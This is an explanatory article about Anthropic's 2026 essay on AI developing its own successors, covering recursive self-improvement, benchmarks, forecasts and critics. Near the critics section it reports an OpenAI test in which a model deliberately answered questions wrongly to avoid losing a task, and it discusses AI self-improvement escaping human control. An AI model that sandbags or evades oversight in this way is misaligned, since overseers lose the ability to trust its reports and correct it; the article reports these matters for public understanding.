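# Anthropic's essay "When AI builds itself" and the debate over AI that develops its own successors

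## The essay, its authors and the terms it uses

*When AI builds itself* is an essay about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to develop further AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research unit inside Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The company published it on 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark combine public test results with previously unreleased figures from Anthropic. They conclude that AI already speeds up AI development. If the trend went far enough, with enough computing power, it would lead to a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and they think this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

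They wrote for people outside the industry and assumed no technical training. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that the company wanted lawmakers to know about the idea before they started hearing about it in earnest. The essay ends with a plan to bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies over the following months. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) found the prose "breezy and sometimes casual" for such a large thesis.

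### The authors and the Institute

Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the Institute and is Head of Public Benefit. Favaro came to AI from security policy. According to The Org's profile *Marina Favaro*, she managed a project on emerging technologies at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, ran a programme on emerging technologies and arms control at the think tank BASIC, and worked as an analyst at RAND Europe. Her background may explain why the essay's last pages treat a slowdown of AI development as an arms control problem and cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent.

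Anthropic announced the Institute on 11 March 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). It combined three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which looks for the limits of what AI systems can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use them; and Economic Research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the initial staff at about 30. Anthropic says the Institute's purpose is to tell the world what the company learns while building its models, because only the builders have access to some of the relevant information.

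In the research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published on 7 May, the Institute promised more detail on how much AI tools had sped up the company's work, and ideas about what recursive self-improvement might imply. The essay followed four weeks later. Such disclosures matter because outsiders have few other sources. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a closed workshop held in July 2025 for staff of leading AI companies, academics and officials. They found that public knowledge of how AI contributes to AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. The essay is also a voluntary release, and its internal figures come from Anthropic's own records and a poll of its employees.

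### Recursive self-improvement

Favaro and Clark use the term recursive self-improvement for "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The process is recursive because each successor could then build the next. They write, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." They say it has not happened because Claude still falls well short of people at choosing what to aim for. They also say it may never happen because progress could stall for lack of a new idea, or of chips and electricity, though they consider a stall unlikely.

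"When AI builds itself" gives no date for when AI will develop its own successor. In early May, a month before the essay, Clark put the chance of a model carrying out the whole training of its successor before 2029 at 60% or more, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay does not include that forecast.

The essay's definition requires autonomy but no particular speed. A system that built its successor unaided would meet it even if it improved slowly. If people used AI to improve models very fast but still set every goal themselves, that would not meet the definition.

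Speed was central to the idea when it first appeared. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Many later quotations omit his proviso, included in a longer extract on Bookmate, that the machine must be docile enough to tell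 people how to keep it under control.

The newer term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, who used it from 2001 in connection with what he called "seed AI", a system that improves its own design. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant self-improvement that raises a system's capacity to improve further, rather than its performance at some task. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) did not take Good's "unquestionably" for granted and argued that the outcome depends on returns, meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to redesign itself. The process dies out if returns are poor and becomes an explosion if they are high enough.

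For decades, only a small circle discussed these topics. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that by 2026 ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was hosting a workshop on recursive self-improvement, although many researchers still rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion.

As the term "recursive self-improvement" spread, its meaning broadened. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to cases ranging from people still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes gains that soon fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how human-level AI might give way to something far more capable, uses a similarly wide definition, in which AI helps with its own research and development and the better systems that result can help more. In this wide sense, the process has already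 begun. Before the essay appeared, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was "a present phenomenon", a remark quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

Hubinger does not contradict Favaro and Clark, because their statement that "we are not there yet" refers to something much more demanding. Part of the public disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has started is about what the term means, and no measurement could settle that part. Toner and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate term for the weaker phenomenon, the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D), by which they mean any use of AI that accelerates progress in making AI.

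### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is among the best AI models that exist. Like other large language models, it is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training automatically adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect raw data, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and trying to limit private or copyrighted content. In pre-training, the model learns from this data, typically by predicting the next piece of a text, and acquires its general abilities. This stage needs enormous amounts of compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller and more carefully chosen material, so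 that it follows instructions, solves problems step by step or refuses dangerous requests. They evaluate the model, release it, and continue to monitor and update it.

Researchers can't tell from theory alone which change to this recipe will help most, so much of the work is running experiments. They often try an idea on a small model first, because a full training run is far too expensive to repeat for every idea. Favaro and Clark divide the work into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

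Toner and colleagues draw much the same distinction between two jobs at frontier companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get chips. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and build the simulated environments in which models train. At the time of their workshop, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding, but it also had other uses. One participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Developers also rely heavily on language models as judges, which filter training data and grade other models' answers. Some of Anthropic's figures in the essay depend on such a judge, with one instance of Claude deciding whether another has succeeded.

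An AI company also has to raise money, hire people and buy or rent hardware. Favaro and Clark do not mention these tasks in the essay's definition of recursive self-improvement, and they treat compute as something the system would need from outside.

### From chatbots to agents

A coding agent is the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it runs inside a program that lets it act instead of only returning text for a person to use. It can open the files of a software project, change them, run the result, read the error messages and try again, for many rounds, before it reports back. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication on its early uses inside the company. New data scientists had it read all of the team's source code and explain which data sources fed which charts. Security engineers gave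 it the records of a fault, and it helped them resolve problems that usually took 10 to 15 minutes of reading by hand in a third of the time.

According to Favaro and Clark, people at Anthropic have handed work over to AI tools in stages. Between 2021 and 2023, while the company built the first Claude, people wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any technology company. Between 2023 and 2025, they asked early chatbots for snippets of code and copied them into their text editors. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. By the time of the essay, agents could also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. To delegate, one instance of the model splits up a job, starts more instances and gives each a part.

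The timeline has one more entry, "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?". In it, agents can build and train models themselves, and Claude could continuously improve future versions of itself. Unlike the earlier entries, which record company history, this one is an extrapolation. It is also uncertain how far off the step is. Axios quoted Anthropic as placing it "in the near future", while the timeline on the company's page has only "in the future".

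From one period to the next, people hand over larger pieces of work, first a snippet, then a file, then several hours of labour. They still decide what the work is for and assign it, even when an agent can complete a ten-hour job. The final entry in the timeline requires that to change as well.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt them. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Favaro and Clark cite a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Claude Mythos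 Preview, a model from April 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

These figures are easy to misread, and the essay's wording sometimes adds to the confusion. The hours are the time a task takes a person. A model with a 12-hour horizon may need much less time, or more, and the figure does not measure how long it can run unattended, although Favaro and Clark write that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. They also write of tasks that models can "reliably complete", but a model fails half the tasks at the length of its horizon. In a footnote, they give the 50% standard and add that the trend looks the same at 80%. The horizons are shorter at 80%.

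### Circumstances and first coverage

Anthropic was already much in the news when the essay appeared. In April it had declined to release Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model too good at finding weaknesses in software, and had given access only to selected organisations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* for Fortune that the company filed confidential papers for a stock market listing days before the essay, soon after reaching a valuation of $965 billion. The timing led some observers to suspect that the essay was meant as publicity. It still spread widely, and *RSI Is the New AGI* credits it with making "recursive self-improvement" a common phrase on social media.

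In June 2026, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and that Anthropic expected to do so if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They did not ask anyone to stop. Fortune's headline said Anthropic was urging "a global pause on development", and the condition appeared only in the body of Nolan's article. Scientific American's article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, quoted the company's careful wording but then referred to "the call for a pause".

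## Anthropic's argument that AI could come to build its own successors

Favaro and Clark spread their reasoning over the whole essay and never state it as a formal argument. In its strongest form, their reasoning has six steps.

1. People who make AI do three kinds of work: they carry out tasks that someone else has specified, they find methods for reaching goals that someone else has set, and they choose goals. (A description of jobs at Anthropic.)
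2. Claude already carries out specified tasks as well as skilled people or better, and often finds the method too. (Measured, with Anthropic's own records and public benchmarks.)
3. These abilities will keep growing at something like their present rate. (Extrapolated from curves that have not yet bent.)
4. Most progress in AI comes from incremental work that Claude can do or soon will, so AI will speed up AI development even if people go on choosing every goal. (Argued from the field's recent history, without a measurement.)
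5. Models will also learn to choose goals well. (Argued mainly by analogy with other skills that models once lacked.)
6. A system that can do all three kinds of work, and has enough compute, can design and develop its own successor. (Nearly true by definition.)

"When AI builds itself" concludes that AI could come to build its own successors before most institutions are ready. On the day of publication, Axios quoted a more concrete version, in which each Claude builds the next without human involvement.

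Favaro and Clark say only that models might learn to choose goals, which is a weaker claim than this summary suggests, and they conclude only that AI could come to build its own successors. To reject that conclusion outright, a critic would have to show that models can never acquire this kind of judgement, or that chips and electricity will run out first. The timing is easier to dispute because it depends on the extrapolation. A critic who rejects only the claim about choosing goals should still expect AI to speed up AI development, with people in charge of it.

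### Three levels of work

The three kinds of work are based on how careers develop at Anthropic. A new employee gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, the employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the approach. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention, for example by choosing what a team should build next quarter.

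Claude has done best on specified tasks. It writes most of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems, and it far outperforms a skilled person on a standard exercise in speeding up a small training program.

Favaro and Clark say AI has also reached the next level in engineering, where people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one of their examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix.

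Anthropic makes a weaker general claim about research, which is that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The essay does describe one project in which Claude agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Newer evidence also covers AI agents' choice of methods. In issue 481 of his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine learning tasks modelled on work at AI companies and universities. An agent gets a task description, a few sample cases, a 12-hour session on an ordinary computer and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and training. The benchmark's designers decide what each model is for, but the agent decides what kind of model to use, where to get the data and how to train. Stronger agents reliably produced better models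 when they had more money. In 28% of attempts, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

Favaro and Clark report that Claude is worse than people at choosing goals in both engineering and research, but they do not measure how much worse. In the essay's closest test, models proposed the next step in research sessions that had gone off course, but a researcher had already decided what to investigate. The essay therefore has many measurements of performance on specified tasks, fewer of finding methods, and none of choosing goals, the ability its conclusion depends on most.

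The comparison with a career may also make the last step look more natural than it is. Employees who do well at assigned tasks often develop good judgement about goals, because they see over the years which projects succeed. People disagree about whether a model that improves at assigned tasks will develop the same judgement.

### Why research taste might matter less than it seems

In a section headed "What if we're wrong?", Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing what to work on matters more than everything else in research. If so, Claude would be a capable assistant but could not drive progress on its own. They concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs could produce the missing judgement.

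Favaro and Clark answer that AI seldom advances through sudden insight. The two exceptions they name are the Transformer, the network design that all current frontier models use, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each input. Such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is very good at this work. They cite Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and say that machines are taking over more and more of the perspiration. The speed of research then depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run at once and how quickly it gets the results.

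Clark (2026) made much of this argument a month earlier in *Import AI 455*, a long essay on which Favaro gave comments. Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and mostly favours Lego. Many experiments are variations on earlier ones with different settings. Intuition helps researchers pick which settings to vary, but software can also search through them, as an early technique called neural architecture search did for network design.

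The newsletter and the June essay draw different conclusions from the same reasoning. In the newsletter, Clark writes that it "feels safe to bet" that even uncreative AI systems can push themselves forward, though more slowly than creative ones. If he is right, AI could build its own successors without ever acquiring research taste, and the argument would not need its weakest step. The June essay is more cautious. In its "conservative reading", Claude never acquires good taste, people keep choosing the direction, and each person steers far more work than before.

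Favaro and Clark suppose that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, but they do not say how anyone could measure that share. If it is 5%, and Claude takes over the other 95% without taking any human time, a person could direct 20 projects instead of one. At 2%, the figure would be 50. These are upper limits, because they leave out the time people spend checking Claude's work and the chips that the extra projects need.

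The argument has a further weakness. It shows that most of the work is incremental, but incremental work could fill 99% of researchers' hours and still account for much less than 99% of the progress. Clark writes that a rare new idea can make AI development dramatically more efficient. If a few such ideas produced much of the improvement since 2017, when the Transformer appeared, automating everything else would help less than its share of the hours suggests. A breakdown of past gains by source would be direct evidence on this, but neither text contains one.

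Favaro and Clark also suggest that research taste could be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. Models once could not explain why a joke is funny, work out what another person believes, or solve linguistic riddles, and now they can. People have been wrong before about what models would never learn, but models have far fewer examples of good research taste to learn from than they had for these skills. The internet is full of jokes and conversations, and a person can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, whereas it may take months of expensive experiments to find out whether a research direction was a good one. Favaro and Clark point to early signs of better research judgement in Claude, though they call these signs narrow.

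### Three possible futures

According to Favaro and Clark, what happens next depends on whether the trend continues and on what people decide to do if it does. They describe three futures that differ mainly in how far the trend goes. At the end of the essay, they consider the possibility that developers deliberately slow down.

In one future, progress stalls because the steep curves turn out to be S-shaped and flatten. More data and compute may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case the field would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. Limits on chip production, power grids or the connections between chips could also stall progress, as could a sudden shock to the supply of chips or electricity. Favaro and Clark expect major changes even then, since most of the economy has barely begun to use existing models. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing,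 the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the model found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software, and repairing them became harder than finding them. A company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. This future would give governments the most time to adapt, but Favaro and Clark include it only "for completeness", because every ability they can measure has so far followed the same curve.

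In another scenario, efficiency gains compound. AI does most of the work of AI development, while people still set research directions and judge the results. This could happen if the present trend continues, even if models never acquire research taste. A company of 100 could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A government could use the same leverage to watch its whole population, and propagandists could use it to tailor messages to each reader. Favaro and Clark expect the slowest remaining steps to limit the overall pace. They say Anthropic has already met one such limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

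The last future Favaro and Clark describe is full recursive self-improvement. It requires the trend to continue and models to acquire what they call "the capabilities inherent to transformative human ingenuity". The pace of progress would then depend on compute and how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to use it. People would mostly oversee and check a "virtual lab" run by AI systems, and the same systems could probably do research in other sciences. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this future, because small faults in one model could grow as it builds the next. They also expect daily life to change more slowly than the laboratory, because more intelligence does not shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects or make an election come sooner.

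They write that the evidence suggests "we're likely heading into" the future in which gains compound and people still direct the work. *RSI Is the New AGI* takes this to mean that Anthropic considers that future the most likely of the three. The wording leaves open whether it would be a lasting arrangement or a stage of a year or two on the way to full recursive self-improvement, and institutions would have to prepare very differently for each. Clark's own forecast suggests he expected a short stage.

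### Clark's forecast

In *Import AI 455*, Clark explained his 60% forecast for the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at 30% and did not expect a frontier model to train its own successor in 2026. He thought someone might demonstrate the process on a smaller model within a year or two, since frontier models cost much more and take the work of many very capable people. He called his view reluctant and wrote that he was not sure society was ready.

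His evidence was a "mosaic" of public test results. He acknowledged that each test has flaws and asked readers to look at the overall trend. Three of the tests have results over a long enough period to show how quickly models improved.

| Test | What the AI system has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix reported faults in real software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Mythos Preview, 2026) |
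| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build machine learning systems for 75 past competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

On a harder test, PostTrainBench, AI systems fine-tune small language models to raise their scores on other benchmarks. By April 2026, models fine-tuned by the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, while those fine-tuned by professional researchers scored 51%. Clark also relied on METR's time horizons. In the essay, he and Favaro extrapolate that AI will be able to do tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months, as they report, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours within a year.

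Clark also expected at least some progress towards automating AI research because so much money was behind it. OpenAI was aiming to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. Clark told Axios that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

From this evidence, Clark concluded that AI could automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. He was less sure about research. He put the chance for 2027 no higher than 30% because he thought AI research needs some creativity, which models had not yet shown "in a transformative and major way". When mathematicians used a Google system on about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős, it produced 13 solutions, only one of which they considered even mildly interesting. Clark also noted that in the ten years since the program AlphaGo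 surprised Go players with its "move 37", no greater example of machine insight had replaced it.

He also wrote that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, this will reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people will have to invent something new. By his own figures, that outcome had about a 40% chance, and it closely resembles the stalled future in the June essay. A reader of the essay would probably guess a much lower number, because the essay mentions a stall only for completeness.

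By October, Clark thought it more likely that full recursive self-improvement would become possible in 2027, as he wrote in *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026). Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), a newspaper report in Hindi, described this as bringing his estimate forward by a year. Clark gave two reasons, both about creativity: AI systems had made great advances in mathematics, and models had improved quickly on TasteVal, a new benchmark of research taste from P-Zero Research. P-Zero Research estimated that scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months, and that Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken its human experts. However, TasteVal gives every model a fixed research problem and measures how well it designs and interprets experiments. In the essay's terms, it tests whether models can find a method, but not whether they can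 choose a goal.

The mathematical results are stronger evidence of creativity than anything Clark had in May. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that a system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008, completing the proof on the third day. In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund on 17 October, Clark had called creativity one of the last frontiers of AI capability. He argued that AI able to make breakthroughs in science should also be able to make them in AI research. The lecture text, in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), also makes a more modest claim about the present, that AI "is contributing to its own development".

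Extending the argument from mathematics to AI research again relies on an analogy. Clark himself warned in May that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to invention by AI. A computer can check every line of a proof, as one did for the quantum computing result, but no program can confirm that a research direction is worth using a company's chips for a year. People had also already identified the conjecture as an important problem. The proof weakens the objection that models only recombine familiar methods, but it provides less evidence about whether they can decide what to work on.

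Clark's dates no longer stand out among forecasts. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic officially told the US government in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Clark's figures in May 2026 were more cautious. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They had moved their forecasts earlier after METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

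Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He distinguishes automated AI research from superintelligence and argues that METR's findings bear only on the former. AI that is excellent at AI research could still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. Clark's 60% estimate also covers only the automation of AI research. The third future in *When AI builds itself* goes further, because Favaro and Clark expect the skills of an automated AI researcher to carry over to the rest of science.

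## How outside critics and commentators answered

People who doubted "When AI builds itself" usually gave one of three reasons. They said that writing code is not the same as making AI more intelligent, that no outsider had audited Anthropic's figures, or that a company about to sell shares benefits from the claim. Commentators often treated these as one objection, but they need separate answers. An audit could confirm every figure in the essay without showing that Claude's code makes later models smarter, and a company with a strong motive to exaggerate may still be right.

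Some outsiders, including two computer scientists at the University of Galway, thought the essay was too cautious. The two started their argument from the figures on AI-written code that the doubters dismissed.

### Code and intelligence

In June 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, published a post called "No need to panic". Several commenters on the post responded to Anthropic's statement that its engineers ship eight times as much code as before. "So the argument for recursive self-improvement is 'lines of code go up'?" one asked. Another pointed out that by this measure compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into the much longer low-level code that a machine runs, have been writing most software for decades. This reader thought specifying programs in English was useful, but wanted evidence of value created.

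The compiler comparison is a good reason not to treat Claude's share of the code as a sign of independence, since nobody expects a compiler to start designing software. But compilers made programmers far more productive, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI development isn't speeding up. It also doesn't fit cases where Claude chooses the method. A compiler follows instructions that already settle what the program will do, while the Anthropic engineer whose training jobs were crashing gave Claude little more than access to the machines, and Claude found the fault.

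Another of Marcus's readers argued that better code can make a model faster or more efficient but not more intelligent, because intelligence depends on the quality of the data. Tidier software around an unchanged model would add little, but AI companies write much of their code to produce, clean and grade training data, or to run the experiments that show which data help. Efficiency also affects ability, because a company whose training code runs faster can train a larger model or try more ideas on the same scarce chips. The same reader doubted that these models could do well on questions whose answers nobody knows. That doubt looks weaker than it did in June, because a system running an Anthropic model has since proved an open conjecture in quantum computing.

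Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was more measured, telling Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, rather than "a great leap". He saw no cause for concern and no clear direction, saying, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." Clark, however, had told Axios a day earlier that "the big story" was that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, contrary to what some people believed.

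The AI researcher Nathan Lambert shared Clark's view of the speed-up but had rejected an intelligence explosion in March, before the essay appeared. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) wrote that coding assistants were bringing very hard technical problems within reach and that a year or more of rapid progress lay ahead. He called self-improvement real but denied that it leads to a fast takeoff, a sudden runaway growth in ability. He was also unsure which tasks models would master that year beyond coding and using a computer through typed commands.

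The Galway computer scientists, James McDermott and a colleague, were more worried. In a July article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, they explain that language models are so good at programming because code is highly structured, simpler than human language, easy to test, and plentiful as training material. Since AI models are themselves made with code, a model can inspect and improve the code that produces models, drawing on most of what people have written. They conclude that everything needed for recursive self-improvement now exists and that the process has begun, although Anthropic says it has not begun.

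McDermott and his colleague cite the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes and what they have seen at their university's annual conference for Ireland's technology industry. Two years earlier, companies there were mostly drawing up strategies for AI coding. A year later they were experimenting with it, and by 2026 they were building it into their ordinary work. This is good evidence that AI coding has spread, but most of those companies do not make AI models.

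They also use "recursive self-improvement" in its wide sense, since they say that people directly supervise Claude's coding. They say each cycle of the present loop takes months or years, because people have to approve steps along the way and training is slow. They still find the loop concerning, because models have already deceived the people overseeing them. In a test that OpenAI created in 2025, a model learned that it would lose a task if it scored above 50% on a set of questions. It then answered only four out of ten correctly, although it had reliably done better outside that test.

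### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026) asked what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. The article, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, appeared in Tech Policy Press on 17 November, soon after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at code and mathematics, and attributes this largely to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give the model problems, such as coding tasks, whose answers a program can check. When the model answers correctly, training makes the kind of text it wrote more likely. Salvaggio says this explanation does not diminish the new abilities. But he argues that progress on checkable tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

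His question about the "self" follows from this. Automatic improvement needs a signal that separates better results from worse ones, and Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that says every such process assumes "some signal can substitute for human judgment". For code, the signal may be whether the program passes its tests. Something also has to change the signal when it stops being useful, and Salvaggio argues that a model cannot yet generate equally good signals for all the layers of its own architecture. What a "self-improving" system can do therefore depends on what one counts as part of it. If it includes the people who write the tests, the system improves, but the model inside it is not improving itself. Anthropic's own example fits this description. Claude agents designed every experiment in the safety project, but people wrote the scoring rules.

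He also expects a closed loop to degrade, as sound does when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. AI agents working in a group are usually copies of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks, whereas improvement needs varied input. As evidence he describes a study from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design a study to answer each question, carry it out and evaluate the results. Human researchers then graded their work. The agents could do the engineering, but Salvaggio writes that they otherwise "failed spectacularly", ignoring feedback and continuing with approaches that had obviously failed.

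The comparison with a microphone is less convincing than the study. An AI system that runs experiments gets new information when a training run fails after the model predicted success, so it is not a closed loop. The agents in the study had such information and used it poorly, which is a more serious problem for anyone who expects AI to run its own research.

Favaro and Clark concede much of this, but reply that models may still acquire the judgement that Claude lacks. They also report "an explosion of new ideas" at Anthropic, more than the company can pursue, which does not sound like convergence. But they attribute it to employees working with Claude, so it doesn't show what Claude would come up with alone. Salvaggio does not call the task impossible, but says it would take a very different arrangement from setting a swarm of agents to work on tasks that a program can grade.

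The range of gradable tasks is also growing. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, already worth about $10 billion, that turns expert work into training exercises for AI. For example, a firm hires a specialist in cross-border leveraged buyouts to build a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these exercises to train their models. AI agents now help make them, for instance by interviewing the specialist. invertedpassion calls this a crude form of recursive improvement that will become more sophisticated, and expects the eventual result to be "jagged", meaning very strong at some things and weak at others.

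This weakens Salvaggio's point about checkable tasks, since an expert's criteria can make a task gradable even if it has no single right answer. It doesn't affect his point about the signal, because the criteria still come from a person. If developers trained models only on criteria written by other models, and human experts still found the models' work improving, the signal would no longer depend on people and Salvaggio's objection would be much weaker.

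### Figures from inside the company

Outsiders can check some of the essay's evidence, including the time horizons and the public benchmarks, but not how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, what 130 employees said about their own output in a poll, or how often Claude succeeds in coding sessions, as judged by another instance of Claude. One of Marcus's readers parodied the essay in a sentence that began "My internal data shows" and ended by insulting Anthropic's marketing staff. Another complained that nearly all the evidence was about processes inside the company and none of it was about outcomes in society.

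Favaro and Clark say they used internal data because public benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from within AI companies. That is a good reason to publish internal figures, but outsiders have no way to verify them and will find even small ambiguities hard to resolve. The essay first gives the baseline for the eightfold rise in code per engineer as 2021–2025, and later as 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives it as the first quarter of 2023. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose in 2025, so a baseline that includes 2025 should give a smaller multiple than one that excludes it. The difference may be slight, but readers would need the underlying numbers to calculate it.

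*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in April that OpenAI's models wrote or helped to write a similar share of the company's code. This makes Anthropic's figure a little more believable, although OpenAI has the same interest in reporting a high number and also counts code that its models only helped to write.

An auditor could verify some of these figures much more easily than others. The share of code could be checked against company records. To check the success rates, people would have to regrade a sample of the sessions and compare their verdicts with Claude's. An auditor could confirm what employees answered in the poll, but not whether they were right about their own productivity. None of these checks could answer the objection about code and intelligence.

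METR gained access to Anthropic and published its assessment in November. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. McDermott and his colleague go further and call for a right to carry out inspections inside AI companies. Their reason, according to Stuff, is that a model that is rapidly improving itself could be out of human control even if the company never released it. They add that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly mention recursive self-improvement. Such inspectors could also check claims like those in the essay, and the company would have less say in what they reported.

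### The share sale

Many commentators connected the essay with Anthropic's plan to sell shares. By November, according to Salvaggio, the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay fascinating and "potentially scary because it's also great marketing". Scientific American quoted a Bluesky post by Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". The magazine asked Anthropic about the criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do, but got no reply.

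Some people suspected a different motive, that Anthropic wanted to hold back its rivals. The Economist, in *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?*, observed that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. But it judged that Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere", because they had worried for years about AI getting out of control. Giansiracusa, however, told Scientific American that he did not think the call to slow down was genuine, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to go "full speed ahead".

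Clark explained to Axios that it is best to "give people a sense of what's coming". A company that wanted publicity could say the same, so his remark does little to help decide between these views.

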